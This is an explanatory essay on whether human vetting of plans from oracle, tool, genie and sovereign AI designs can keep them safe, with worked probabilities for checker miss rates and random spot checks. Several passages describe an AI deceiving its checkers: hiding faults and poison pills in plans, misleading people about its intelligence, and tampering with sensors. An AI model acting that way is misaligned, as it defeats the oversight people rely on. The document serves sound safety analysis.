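# Plan checking in oracle and task-limited AI: how far safety depends on vetting the output

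## Four kinds of advanced AI and what each leaves for people to check

Plan checking means vetting a plan that an AI system has proposed. A plan is any sequence of actions proposed to reach a goal, whether a person or the system will carry it out. Vetting means that someone checks an output before it is used and has the power to reject it. Several designs for very capable AI depend on plan checking. They are meant to make a powerful system safe by limiting it to answering questions, laying out options, or completing one job and stopping, while people decide what happens next.

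Much of the vocabulary for these designs comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Chapter 10 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts machines that far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task into four "castes". An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad, long-range goals without waiting for commands, and a tool computes and displays options without pursuing goals of its own. Bostrom was interested in how to control each of them. The castes also differ in how much checking they leave to the people who read, approve or follow the output, and that difference is easiest to see if all four get the same job. Suppose a health ministry wants to reduce malaria deaths.

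### Oracles

The ministry types a question into the oracle and gets text back. The oracle's main attraction is that its builders can "box" it, which means sealing it in a computer that sends nothing to the outside world except the answer.

How much the ministry has to check depends on what it asks. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether these treated nets will cut deaths in the northern province, may be a single bit, with a few more to express confidence. An open-ended question lets the oracle choose among many truthful answers, and Bostrom notes that its designers would need some measure for ranking them by how informative or appropriate they are. The ministry most wants to ask how to reduce malaria deaths, which is an open-ended question. Any useful answer to "how do I do X?" is a list of things to do, such as buying nets, spraying villages, or releasing mosquitoes carrying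 a gene drive (an engineered genetic change that spreads through a wild population). So a system that only answers questions will still produce plans, and people will carry them out.

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for an outcome that satisfies the wording of a goal but violates its intent. He argues that people who follow an oracle's plan can cause such an outcome just as the machine could by acting itself. A mild case would be a plan that lowered recorded malaria deaths by discouraging clinics from testing for the disease. The ministry can refuse such a plan before buying any nets, and can stop at any later step. But if its officials misjudge the plan, confining the oracle to a box does not protect them, because the harm comes through their own actions.

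Asking only for predictions does not fully avoid this problem. A ministry that reads a forecast of heavy mortality in the north will send its nets north. A forecast that a vaccine programme will fail may scare off the donors who would have made it succeed, and so help cause the failure. When a question has no short factual answer, the oracle also has to choose which true things to mention. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 16* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, described an oracle in this position as "moonlighting as a sovereign when it chooses how to answer". That is a slight overstatement, since readers can ignore a forecast. But a forecast is in one way harder to vet than a plan, because it contains no proposed action for anyone to object to.

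### Tools

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, prompted much of the discussion of tools in 2012. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to take it or change the settings. He described tools and agents as each following two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the intermediate outcomes it expects and other actions that would score well. For the ministry, the parameter might be deaths averted, and the tool might show a dozen ranked programmes, each with a cost and a forecast.

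*Tools versus agents*, a post about Karnofsky's distinction, illustrates the idea with an AI that is asked to "prevent human suffering" and comes up with two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Any user could choose correctly between those. Choosing from the ministry's list would be harder, because a bad malaria programme can look much like a sound one.

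It also matters what the program searches for. Grace contrasts a search for a plan that would work if people followed it with a search for a message that would get results once people had read it. The second search would favour persuasive wording. A program that ranked plans only by the deaths they would avert if followed would not, because it would score a plan too repellent for officials to adopt above a more palatable one that averted fewer deaths. Grace concludes that this kind of search would not produce plans designed to hide their faults, although the user might still fail to notice that a plan would fulfil the instructions in a perverse way.

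A tool is therefore much like an oracle for the person checking its output. The ministry chooses and acts, and if its officials overlook something, the ministry has caused the harm. People disagree about whether a very capable program would stay a passive tool, and Bostrom doubts it would.

### Genies and previews

A genie does the job itself. If told to reduce malaria deaths, it might order the nets, hire the spraying crews, breed the mosquitoes and then stop. In *Task AGI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the safety of advanced AI, calls such a system a task-based AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with a broad range of abilities). "Task-limited AI" is a plainer name for the same thing. Yudkowsky adds that a bounded amount of effort and resources must be enough to complete each order, so that the system gains nothing by continuing. He argues partly that explaining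 what counts as curing cancer, without killing the patients or causing other side effects, is difficult but may be simpler than describing everything that people value. He describes the improvement as only a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

Officials have fewer natural chances to say no with a genie than with an oracle. They can decline to give the command, but once they have given it, they see results instead of proposals unless the designers have built in a pause. Bostrom mentions that the genie could work in stages and let people review each one, or it could offer a preview, describing what it intends to do and what it expects to follow before it acts. If the genie presents a preview and asks for confirmation, the ministry is back where it was with the oracle, reading a plan and a forecast and deciding whether to go ahead, though how much a preview can reveal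 is a separate problem.

Bostrom doubts that people can reliably call a genie off once it has started. If the genie has gone wrong in some benign way, a new command can halt it or reverse what it did. If carrying out the old command has become its final goal, it will disregard the new one. He is also unsure what anyone gains by letting the machine act directly. A system with physical means of acting is much harder to box than one that produces text, and people could instead ask for a blueprint, inspect it and build the thing themselves. A genie adds speed and convenience, but the speed leaves less time for vetting. Officials following an oracle's plan may notice a problem in the third month, when a genie could already have finished.

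### Sovereigns

A sovereign can act to reduce malaria deaths without being asked. It has a standing mandate, perhaps to protect human health, and its goals determine whether it works on malaria and how. It does not submit a plan to the ministry for approval. As Grace observes in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), even an AI that worked in an office and had no ambition to control the world would count as a sovereign.

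With a sovereign, people vet the goal, and they have to do it before launch. Bostrom sees a possible advantage in a system openly built as an agent. If its designers keep its values cleanly separate from its beliefs about the world, they know where to find the criteria it will use to judge every plan it considers. Inspecting those criteria once would then replace inspecting thousands of plans, but a mistake missed in that inspection would affect all of them. Bostrom lists the need to get it right on the first try among the sovereign's features, though he allows that this is true to some extent of every caste. *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI*, a later discussion of the same choice, says that releasing a sovereign means hoping its makers got its motivations "exactly right on the first try".

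Bostrom, who discusses human review of an AI's plans under the heading of "ratification", imagines a project that first builds an oracle solely to forecast what a planned sovereign would do. The oracle might supply pictures of the future, statistics on well-being, and biographies of a few representative people. If the forecast showed a ruined world, the project would scrap the code. Bostrom would give the reviewer only a simple veto, and would end the whole project after a few vetoes, so that she could not adjust every detail of the future to her taste. She would still be judging the sovereign as a whole, and after launch it would carry out the malaria programme and everything else without anyone's approval.

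### The four compared

The table follows the ministry's request through each caste.

| Kind | What comes out | Who acts | When a person can say no | What happens if that person errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A written answer, which may be a plan or a forecast | The ministry | Before acting, and at each step of carrying out the plan | Officials carry out a harmful plan themselves, or a misleading forecast shifts their spending |
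| Tool | A ranked display of possible programmes with expected results | The ministry | When choosing from the display, and at each later step | Officials adopt a programme whose fault they missed |
| Genie | A completed malaria programme, with a preview beforehand if the designers provided one | The system | Before giving the command; at a preview or between stages, if there are any; afterwards only if the genie still obeys | The harm may be complete before anyone sees it |
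| Sovereign | Whatever actions its goals favour, perhaps including a malaria programme | The system | Before launch, by rejecting its goals | The error runs through every later plan, and nobody has a veto |

Existing products fit these castes loosely. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) classed ChatGPT as an oracle, OpenAI's custom GPTs as able to act as genies, "digital government" as a sovereign, and most AI other than chatbots as tools. But the same chatbot can answer a question one minute and carry out a task the next, so the castes describe the arrangement between a system and its users better than the software itself.

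Grace proposed two axes for comparing the four kinds. Goal-directedness is the extent to which an AI acts on a set of preferences, rather than reacting to stimuli or following rules regardless of consequences. Oversight is the degree to which people have an ongoing say in what it does. A sovereign is highly goal-directed and has little oversight, while a genie has plenty of both. Tools, as people usually picture them, pursue no goals and have a user making decisions all the time. Oracles belong with the tools, or with the genies if the oracle is an agent confined to giving answers. Bostrom had no name for systems with little of either quality, which Grace called "autonomous tools". These run unattended without pursuing goals, such as a program that reads scientific papers all day and produces accurate popular books.

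Grace regards the two axes as rough substitutes. Somebody has to care about the goal, so the less the machine directs itself, the more time its users must spend directing it. The burden would be slight if the ministry only had to check once a day on a system that did an enormous amount of work in between, but the work would be very slow if an official had to understand and approve every decision about how the system used its own internal resources. Grace worries that well-overseen systems could lose out to autonomous ones on cost, especially where the oversight mostly guards against unlikely disasters. Tools face the same pressure because a person takes part in every decision.

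### Why the order of safety is unclear

Bostrom thinks oracles would be the safest type in the table and sovereigns the most dangerous if confinement and control were the only considerations, but he gives several reasons to hesitate before accepting that ranking.

The castes can imitate each other. A genie that receives no commands except to answer questions is in effect an oracle, and Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classes oracles as a subtype of genie. An oracle can stand in for a genie if the user asks for step-by-step instructions, and it could even write the source code for one. A sovereign would behave like a genie if its goal were to obey the spirit of the commands its makers would have given one. Bostrom also asks what anyone gains by making a superintelligent genie wait for a command it can predict. He answers that the castes differ in which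 safety precautions suit them, but hardly at all in what they could ultimately achieve. For the ministry, this means that calling a system an oracle does not by itself make it safe. If officials pass each answer to a contractor without reading it, they are in effect using the oracle as a genie.

An oracle or a genie gives great power to its operator, who may be foolish or corrupt. A sovereign could in principle give no person or group special influence over the outcome, and could resist later attempts to change its purpose. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about moral hazard, by which he means the temptation to misuse the machine. This temptation lasts for as long as anyone uses a task-limited system, whereas with a sovereign it falls mainly on the developers, at a stage when they may not yet hold much power. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* treats this as a reason to want a sovereign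 eventually, although the far harder safety problems are a reason not to build one first. It also warns anyone who proposes oversight as the remedy to "think hard about moral hazard in the overseers". Vetting can fail even when the overseer pays close attention, for example if a minister approves a malaria programme because it favours her own province.

Bostrom also worries about artificial goals. A system whose goal is to give correct answers, or to obey single commands faithfully, ranks outcomes differently from the people it serves, and he suggests that even a small mismatch may be unwise. He sees the genie as a compromise that may share the disadvantages of both the oracle and the sovereign. He does not rank the four kinds by safety and leaves that question to further research.

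### Reliance on human safety

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to these debates, later compared the strategies. He collected "success stories", or accounts of how a line of AI safety research might lead to a good outcome, and rated each on several scales. One scale, "reliance on human safety", was how far success depends on people being safe, or on somebody solving the problems that make them unsafe. He described his ratings as subjective and invited readers to dispute them.

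| Strategy | Part played by AI | Autonomy | Difficulty of the safety problems | Reliance on human safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | Takes over the world and optimises it according to human values | High | Very high | Low |
| Pivotal tool | An oracle or task-limited AI performs one limited but decisive act, then waits | Low | Medium | High |
| Corrigible contender | Acts on its users' short-term preferences while competing with other AIs | Medium | High | High |
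| Interim quality-of-life improver | Cures diseases and the like while world powers hold back stronger systems | Low | Low | Medium |
| Research assistant | Helps a leading project extend its lead | Low | Low | Medium |

Dai estimates that moving from the sovereign to the pivotal tool makes the technical problem easier and raises the reliance on people from low to high. The ministry's malaria project would fit best under the interim improver, which he places between the two.

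Dai thought that even careful, well-meaning people could be unsafe. AI could give them power too quickly, or put them in situations too unfamiliar, for their moral development to keep up. It could offer them irresistible things, as video games and social media already do in a weaker form. An AI sincerely trying to help might produce a moral argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. In each case a person still approves what the AI does, but that approval no longer provides much protection. A commenter who cited these examples in the discussion of Dai's table concluded that the problem grows "the more task-shaped the AI becomes", because people then keep control over long-term outcomes and need good judgement.

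The AI researcher David Krueger disputed the rating for the pivotal tool. He had pictured highly competent, safety-conscious developers using the system for a decisive act that would prevent these problems entirely, such as gaining the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects, so he thought the reliance on human safety was low. The same commenter replied that Krueger seemed to be estimating how likely unsafe people were to become a problem, which is different from how much depends on people being safe. The commenter seems right. Choosing excellent people to vet the plans lowers the chance of a bad approval, but the outcome still depends on what they approve.

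## When the safety of a proposed plan rests on the person checking it

Everyone in this debate agrees that a person with a veto gives some protection against a bad plan, but they disagree about how much. If the ministry's oracle almost never proposed a harmful malaria programme, officials could read its plans carelessly and little would go wrong, but if it often did, safety would depend almost entirely on their checking.

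### The two factors

Oracles, tools and genies with previews all produce plans that people then carry out or approve. For such a plan to do harm, the system has to propose it and the checker has to miss what is wrong with it. For any one request, then:

P(people use a harmful plan) = P(the system proposes a harmful plan) × P(the checker misses it, given that the system proposed it)

Anyone who believes that this product is small needs a reason. Sometimes there is evidence about the first factor that doesn't depend on anyone reading the plans, such as how the developers trained the system, or the fact that it is too weak to think of anything very dangerous. Without such evidence, the first factor could be anything up to 1, so only the second can keep the product low, and safety rests on the checker.

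Suppose the ministry will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of adopting a harmful programme each time it asks the system for a proposal. If it has good grounds for thinking that fewer than 1 in 1,000 proposals are harmful, it meets that target even if its officials approve everything. If nine proposals in ten might be harmful, the officials must catch all but about 1 in 900 of the harmful ones. The risk also builds up with use, so a 1 in 1,000 chance per request becomes about a 63% chance of adopting at least one harmful programme over 1,000 independent requests.

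A long run of approved plans is weak evidence about the first factor, because officials would also have recorded a plan as sound if they had approved it by mistake. Only the results of carrying out the plans could reveal such mistakes, and some results take years to appear.

The second factor, the checker's miss rate, also depends on the system, because it covers only the harmful plans that system proposes. An official who catches 99 in 100 of the bad plans her colleagues write may catch a much smaller share of an AI's, so a new planner can change both factors even if the official stays the same. She could reduce her miss rate to zero by rejecting every plan, but then the ministry would have no use for the system.

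### Where harmful plans come from

A badly specified goal can produce a harmful plan without any deception. For example, a plan could lower recorded malaria deaths by discouraging testing, and the proposal may openly include the drop in tests at clinics. A careful reader has a good chance of catching this, but the people who overlooked testing when they wrote the goal may overlook it again when they read the plan.

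A system with hostile aims is harder to check. It pursues an outcome the ministry would refuse, so it has a motive to find gaps in officials' knowledge and propose a plan they will approve that still brings about that outcome. Yudkowsky adds that a system that understands its situation can choose outputs that mislead people about what it is, including how intelligent it is, so good behaviour under inspection is weak evidence that it is safe.

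The system's search can also select for harmful plans that get past the checker, even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose the developers train the planner on officials' approval, or have it draft thousands of programmes and show officials those that a model of them rates highest. A harmful programme with a visible fault scores badly and drops out, while one with a hidden fault keeps its score, so the harmful programmes that remain are the ones officials would miss.

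Yudkowsky points out that people who rate an AI's outputs make systematic errors, and this makes the problem worse. Random errors tend to cancel out over many ratings. But if officials regularly overlook effects on neighbouring countries, training on their approval will favour plans that push harm across the border.

As Grace observed of tools, a search that scored plans only by the results of following them would not favour hidden faults. But the ministry cannot observe the results of a million untried programmes, so it has to score them using a model or people's judgement, and both can be wrong.

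### A million candidate plans

Suppose the planner has a pool of 1,000,000 possible malaria programmes, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The officials approve every sound programme and, by mistake, 1% of the harmful ones. If the ministry drew a programme at random, the chance that it was harmful and the officials approved it would be 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, a risk most ministries would accept.

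There are 1,000 harmful programmes in the pool, however, and if officials miss 1% of them, ten would pass. The planner presents the programme with the highest score, not one drawn at random. If that programme is one of the ten, the officials will approve it, even though they would catch 99% of the harmful programmes in the pool.

This assumes that the officials' mistakes depend on the programme, so that they would miss the same ten every time and selection could pick out those ten. If they instead missed 1% through random lapses of attention, any harmful programme at the top of the list would still have a 99% chance of being rejected.

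The amount of searching also matters. Suppose the score ranks those ten programmes above all the others, and the planner examines a random part of the pool, then presents the highest-scoring programme it found.

| Programmes examined | Chance that the planner presents a harmful one that passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% |
| 100,000 | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

The officials are equally careful in every row. If a ministry tested them on plans from a planner that searched very little, it would learn almost nothing about how well they would check plans from one that searched the whole pool.

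A score could favour those ten because a plan's apparent merit is its real merit plus any error in judging it. Choosing the plans with the highest apparent merit from a large pool tends to favour those whose merit is greatly overestimated. A programme that moves deaths to another country may look cheaper and more effective than any sound programme could be.

But the planner's ranking might have nothing to do with what officials overlook. In that case, if half of the top-ranked programmes were harmful and officials missed 1% of harmful programmes, the chance of adopting a harmful one would be 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%, and the officials would be preventing 99% of the harm. The earlier example shows that a low miss rate can be worthless, but whether it is in practice depends on how closely the planner's score is correlated with the checker's mistakes.

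Asking for another plan after each rejection is also a kind of search. Suppose all 1,000 harmful programmes rank above the sound ones, in an order unrelated to which ones officials miss. Officials who kept asking would reject about 90 on average before approving one of the ten they miss. If they abandoned the project after three rejections, much as Bostrom recommends for his oracle's forecasts, the chance of approving a harmful programme would be about 3%.

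Better checking helps most when no harmful plan can pass it. If a second group of officials also missed 1% of harmful programmes, and its misses were unrelated to the first group's, the expected number getting through would fall from ten to 0.1, but a second group with the same training as the first might miss the same ten.

### Answers that people can check for themselves

If checking a plan takes much less skill than inventing it, ordinary officials could vet the work of a far more capable planner. Computer scientists make this idea precise with NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, which is the conjecture that P does not equal NP.

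In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied the idea to ordinary life. His genie can answer a question only by pointing to evidence that would convince any competent person who examined it, in at most 1,000 characters of plain English. Someone could ask it where the remains of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 are, or where to dig for intact dinosaur DNA. Nobody has to trust this genie, because if it gave a false location for the aircraft, searchers would go there and discover that the answer was wrong. If the genie has nothing to point to, that is also informative, because it means no such evidence exists.

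In the discussion that followed, Aaronson added a rule that anyone who proposed a question had to explain how people would verify the answer, unless that was obvious. A commenter, Ernest Davis, had already challenged one of Aaronson's own questions, which asked for the location of the Ark of the Covenant. Davis asked how anyone who dug it up could tell that it was the Ark.

Another commenter, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, raised the problem that somebody who wants to stop climate change can ask this genie only for a plan that people will expect to work, which is not necessarily one that would work. He thought the problem remained even for something as definite as the design of a fusion power plant, because people are bad at verifying. As a partial remedy, he suggested asking the genie whether any argument would convince people that a given plan was really bad. He still suspected that an adversarial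 oracle was far more likely to lead to dystopia than to utopia.

His objection holds even if the genie is not hostile, because asking for a plan that people will believe in already means searching for one they will approve. Aaronson's genie is therefore useful mainly for questions whose evidence already exists. The ministry could ask which district has an unreported outbreak, and a team with test kits could check the answer within a week. If the ministry asked which programme would save the most lives without serious side effects, the team could not check the answer, because it would depend on events that have not happened.

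### Showing that a plan works and showing that it is safe

John Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argued that people expect checking a solution to be easier than producing one because they are thinking of problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. Programs that halt are a counterexample. Anyone can write a program that prints one word and stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

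Critics answered that a checker seldom has to accept whatever they are given. Someone who asks for a program that halts and receives an incomprehensible one can ask for a simpler program or a proof that it halts. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two large primes but very hard to recognise that the result is a product of exactly two primes. The check becomes easy if the supplier also provides the primes.

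This is right but limited. It suggests a sensible rule for the ministry, which is to refuse any plan its officials cannot follow, but the rule does not help with plans they wrongly think they can follow. Wentworth replied that an adversary would look for cases that fool both the checker and the checker's test, so the checker would see no reason to send the plan back.

He also traced the difficulty to the words "for all". A trial in a few villages can show that treated nets reduce deaths there, but showing that a programme has no serious bad effects requires ruling out every bad effect it could have. A participant in the debate compared this with checking that a plan contains no hidden message, which isn't easy even when the checker has the plan and there is no message to find. One bad consequence is enough to refute the claim that a plan is safe, but there may be no comparably short way to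 establish that it is safe.

The same asymmetry can help the checker, because a fault may be easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to find all the subtle bugs in it, but if a second model points to a possible bug, judging whether it is real is much easier than finding it would have been. The ministry could use a second AI to look for faults in each proposed programme and have its officials judge whether those faults are real.

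A critic of this kind would lower the miss rate, perhaps by a lot. In the example with a million plans, a critic that exposed nine of the ten programmes that officials miss would leave one. A random draw would be very unlikely to pick that programme, but the critic would offer no protection if a planner ranked it first. If the critic found nothing wrong with a programme, the programme might be sound or the critic might have missed the fault. One participant observed that repeatedly finding and fixing problems does not by itself justify believing that none are left.

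Wentworth's opponents asked for a real example of software with a flaw that people could not recognise even after someone pointed it out. He replied that such cases would be hard to notice even if they were common, so the lack of known examples was very weak evidence against them. He suggested jury trials as indirect evidence, because juries are unreliable even though lawyers on each side point out the flaws in the other's case. Another participant fairly objected that juries might be unreliable for other reasons.

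Wentworth's reply makes his view hard to test, but people sometimes miss serious faults for a long time. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before anyone found his unintentional error.

### Plans beyond the checker's knowledge

Yudkowsky makes the most sweeping claim against human checking. He argues that no AI output is both simple enough for people to check first and powerful enough to achieve what he calls a pivotal act, a feat that stops anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world. He reasons that if people could already devise such a plan, they would not need the AI. The plan must therefore depend on things that the AI has worked out and they have not, so they cannot foresee all its results from their own knowledge. In his view, an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance is much weaker than people in the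 relevant field.

His example is an air conditioner. If someone showed the correct design to people in the thirteenth century, they would not understand why cold air came out, because the machine depends on physical laws they did not know. Someone checking a very capable AI's plan might likewise read an accurate plan without seeing what it would do.

People often understand things they could not have discovered, which weakens one step in this argument. A mathematician can follow a proof she would never have found. Similarly, an AI could give officials its malaria programme and also teach them the facts behind it. The officials would then have to check the lesson too, but they might be able to test parts of it by experiment.

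No ordinary plan meets Yudkowsky's standard of understanding every effect. Ministries approve vaccines without understanding all their effects because they can run trials, but trials work best for effects that appear quickly and close to the test. The thirteenth-century readers could have built the air conditioner and felt the cold air, but this would not have taught them that some refrigerants damage the ozone layer. Scientists recognised that damage only decades after those refrigerants came into use.

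In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe. He called Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". It did not fit his experience of research and development, where he thought verifying work was much easier than producing it in virtually every field. People can recognise a good computer science paper they could not have written, or test a graphics chip they could not have designed.

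He also rejected the idea that safety needs a single decisive act. AI systems could reduce the danger by helping with alignment research and demonstrating the risks convincingly. Such contributions can be smaller and easier to check than a plan that has to save the world by itself. So even if Yudkowsky is right about pivotal acts, he could be wrong about most of the plans people would want from an AI.

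Christiano conceded that there is probably no physical reward signal that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to pursue as hard as possible. In a footnote he listed difficulties that he considers as serious as Yudkowsky's. An AI might tamper with sensors by exploiting facts unknown to people, who could then examine the proposed actions for a very long time without recognising the tampering. Some bad actions might have no consequences that people could understand until many years later. For plans like these, the checker's miss rate would be close to 1. Christiano also said that the ease of checking was not part of his central plan for making AI safe.

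Much of the argument conflates the claim that checking is easier than producing with the claim that checking is easy enough. If a human team would need 1,000 years to devise a programme and 100 years to check it, checking is ten times easier, but the ministry still couldn't do it. Only the second claim is relevant to the miss rate. Wentworth returned to this in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he guessed that Christiano's underlying intuition was stronger than his slogan, and was that verifying solutions is generally easy.

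Wentworth argued that people can outsource the making of things with easily checked properties, but that those properties seldom include everything that matters. He said that he had often sat at a desk until his neck hurt and only then realized that the screen was at an awkward angle. His critics replied that they could still tell whether a chair was comfortable far more easily than they could build one. Both points are true of chairs, where someone who misses a fault gets a sore neck and can then change chairs. But if a ministry missed a fault in a plan to release mosquitoes carrying a gene drive, it might not be able to get them back.

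Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples that favour Christiano. A crossword takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly tell whether the site is working. But a working site can still leak its users' private data, so the quick check covers only part of what its owners care about.

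Wei thinks the asymmetry is especially important now that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, works on a wide range of tasks. Developers can easily reward success where it is easy to check. That could produce planners that are very good at meeting easily measured targets, while the developers' own judgement still limits training on everything else. The ministry might get a planner that is excellent at reducing the death count but much less reliable about side effects.

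### Systems that only write plans down

Preventing an AI from acting in the world may not be enough to make it safe. The AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in September 2021. Ngo proposed a planner that only wrote down plans for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how it would choose which plans to show them. He said that if an AI designed nanomachines (machines built at the scale of molecules), it would make no obvious difference whether it sent the DNA sequences directly to a laboratory or people read them and typed them into an email.

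Ngo predicted part of Yudkowsky's explanation, which is that developers who improve a planner by giving feedback on its plans can't ensure that it learns to make good plans instead of plans that receive good feedback. Yudkowsky agreed that selecting for human approval is still selecting for an outcome in the world. He added that even if the developers got exactly what they asked for, there would be a problem because the output would still be a course of action that steered events towards some result. He thinks the danger comes from the power of the plan and the search that found it, no matter who carries out the plan.

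Ngo then described a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky accepted that this might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". Anyone could give it the real world as its hypothetical situation, which would make it an ordinary powerful planner. He also worried that an output that would kill its imaginary readers or corrupt their minds might do the same to real ones. The two-factor formula does not count such harm, because it happens while the checker is reading the output.

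Ngo's last suggestion was to have the system give only a short, high-level description of its plan, which would leave less room for harmful detail. Yudkowsky answered that he could easily write a safe program that told Ngo to go save the world. He said the danger comes from how hard a system has to work to find a plan that would succeed. Ngo hoped that training could produce a system that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a nanomachine designer that spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators would still be lethal.

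The email example is convincing because nobody in it does any checking. Someone who copies out a DNA sequence without knowing what it does will miss every fault, so the second factor is 1. Officials who read a page about spraying houses before the rainy season are in a much better position to find faults. Short plans help them too, but somebody has to fill in the details afterwards. If the ministry's staff do it, the plan can use only what they know, and if the AI does it, the officials still have a long plan to check.

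Later in 2021, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discussed the same question with Yudkowsky and claimed less for plan-writing systems than Ngo had. He said that a plan the AI did not carry out itself could cause extinction only if it was so complicated that the people following it did not realise where it led. Having an AI only write plans would therefore, in his view, raise the level of intelligence at which it became catastrophically dangerous, even if it did not solve the problem. He thought there was a reasonable chance that this and similar measures would be enough until AI systems could do something decisive about the risk.

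Yudkowsky argued that having an AI only propose plans would not be significantly safer if the plans were powerful enough for humans to save the world with them. If the plans were weaker than that, he said, the AI would be no more useful than a rock. He complained that optimists kept their proposals vague so that they could picture nanotechnology designs when asked about the system's power and a hint for a mathematician when asked about its safety. An actual nanotechnology design, he argued, would contain megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and no human could check what all of them were for.

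Shah's position is more plausible for plans of ordinary size. A person still has some chance of spotting a fault in a useful plan, and many plans are more ambitious than a literature review but less ambitious than a nanofactory. But Yudkowsky is right to demand concrete cases, as the malaria programme shows. An entomologist can read a spraying schedule in an afternoon, and the ministry can abandon it after a month. A gene drive might save many more lives, but its effects would depend on how the altered mosquitoes spread and what else changed as they did, and the officials would have to approve it before they could observe most of this.

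## The 2012 Oracle AI proposal: checkable questions and random spot checks

Officials can avoid approving something like a gene drive on trust by deciding beforehand which questions to ask an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers how to choose those questions and test the answers, among many other ways of controlling an oracle. The three were colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong covered much of the same ground in a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Both papers allow for an oracle that is much more intelligent than its users and does not share their aims.

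### Choosing the questions

Armstrong and colleagues divide questions into predictions and problems. Predictions are questions about what will happen, such as how many people will catch malaria next year if the ministry buys a million nets. Problems are questions about how to achieve something, such as how to make a net that keeps its insecticide longer, and their answers are designs or plans.

People can check a prediction by waiting, but by then they have usually acted on it, which may have changed the result. They can often test a solution, however, before they rely on it. For example, the ministry could wash a sample net twenty times and see whether it still kills mosquitoes.

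"Thinking Inside the Box" favours questions whose answers people can check independently, reverse and understand. It contrasts a design for a bulldozer with a plan for the world economy. Engineers can read the bulldozer's drawings, build one, drive it round a quarry and scrap it if it performs badly. They can't test an economic plan on a separate world economy first. Its results would take years to appear, and by then they would be hard to separate from the effects of other events. Reversing the policy would not restore the jobs or savings people had lost.

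Independence matters because an oracle can make the same error twice. If the ministry tests a forecast with a mosquito population model that the oracle also wrote, the test may repeat the original error. Understanding helps people find faults that no test would trigger. Armstrong warns in the companion paper that an oracle could offer brilliant technology containing undetectable "poison pills". A bulldozer's control software might contain one that a week of testing in the quarry would never trigger, but engineers who understood the machine could write their own software instead.

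Reversibility limits the damage when the checkers miss something. But it is harder to preserve than it looks, because people could come to depend on an oracle so heavily that they would not dare to turn it off, as Armstrong also warns. The ministry might be able to reverse any one of a thousand answers and still be unable to manage without the oracle.

The difference in difficulty between checking an answer and producing one also varies by subject. A participant in a forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* thought it was large in mathematics but small where everything depends on complicated judgement. Many valuable questions fall in between, and good ones have been so hard to find that Armstrong ran a *Contest* in 2019 with $1,000 in prizes for suggestions.

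### What a thousand random checks can establish

Even if every question is checkable, a busy ministry won't have time to check every answer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that users ask only questions that people could answer for themselves, given enough time, and then pick about a thousand of the oracle's answers at random and check each one exhaustively. If even one was wrong, users would reject everything the oracle had told them.

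Suppose the ministry asks 10,000 questions and checks 1,000 of the answers. If a fraction p of the oracle's answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors is about (1 − p)^1000. At an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 1 in 23,000, so a clean sample practically rules out an error rate that high. To find the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, the ministry sets the chance of a clean sample equal to 5%:

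(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.003

If 1,000 random checks turn up no errors, the error rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a sample with no errors would occur less than one time in twenty. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.

Armstrong points out that the result does not depend on how many questions the users ask. A thousand checks would give about the same limit for a million answers as for 10,000. If each check took a team two weeks, the sample would take one team about 38 years, while checking all 10,000 answers would take about 385. A ministry with a few dozen teams could realistically check only the sample.

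But with an error rate of 0.3%, about 30 of the 10,000 answers could still be wrong, and the ministry would not know which ones. Suppose one of the 10,000 is harmful, perhaps a recommended insecticide dose that would poison a town's water. A random sample of 1,000 has a 10% chance of including that answer, so there is a 90% chance that the ministry would miss it and use the dose.

| Harmful answers among the 10,000 | Chance that 1,000 random checks find at least one |
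|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |
| 100 | More than 99.99% |

If only one of the 10,000 answers were harmful, the ministry would have to check 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it, so the oracle would save very little work.

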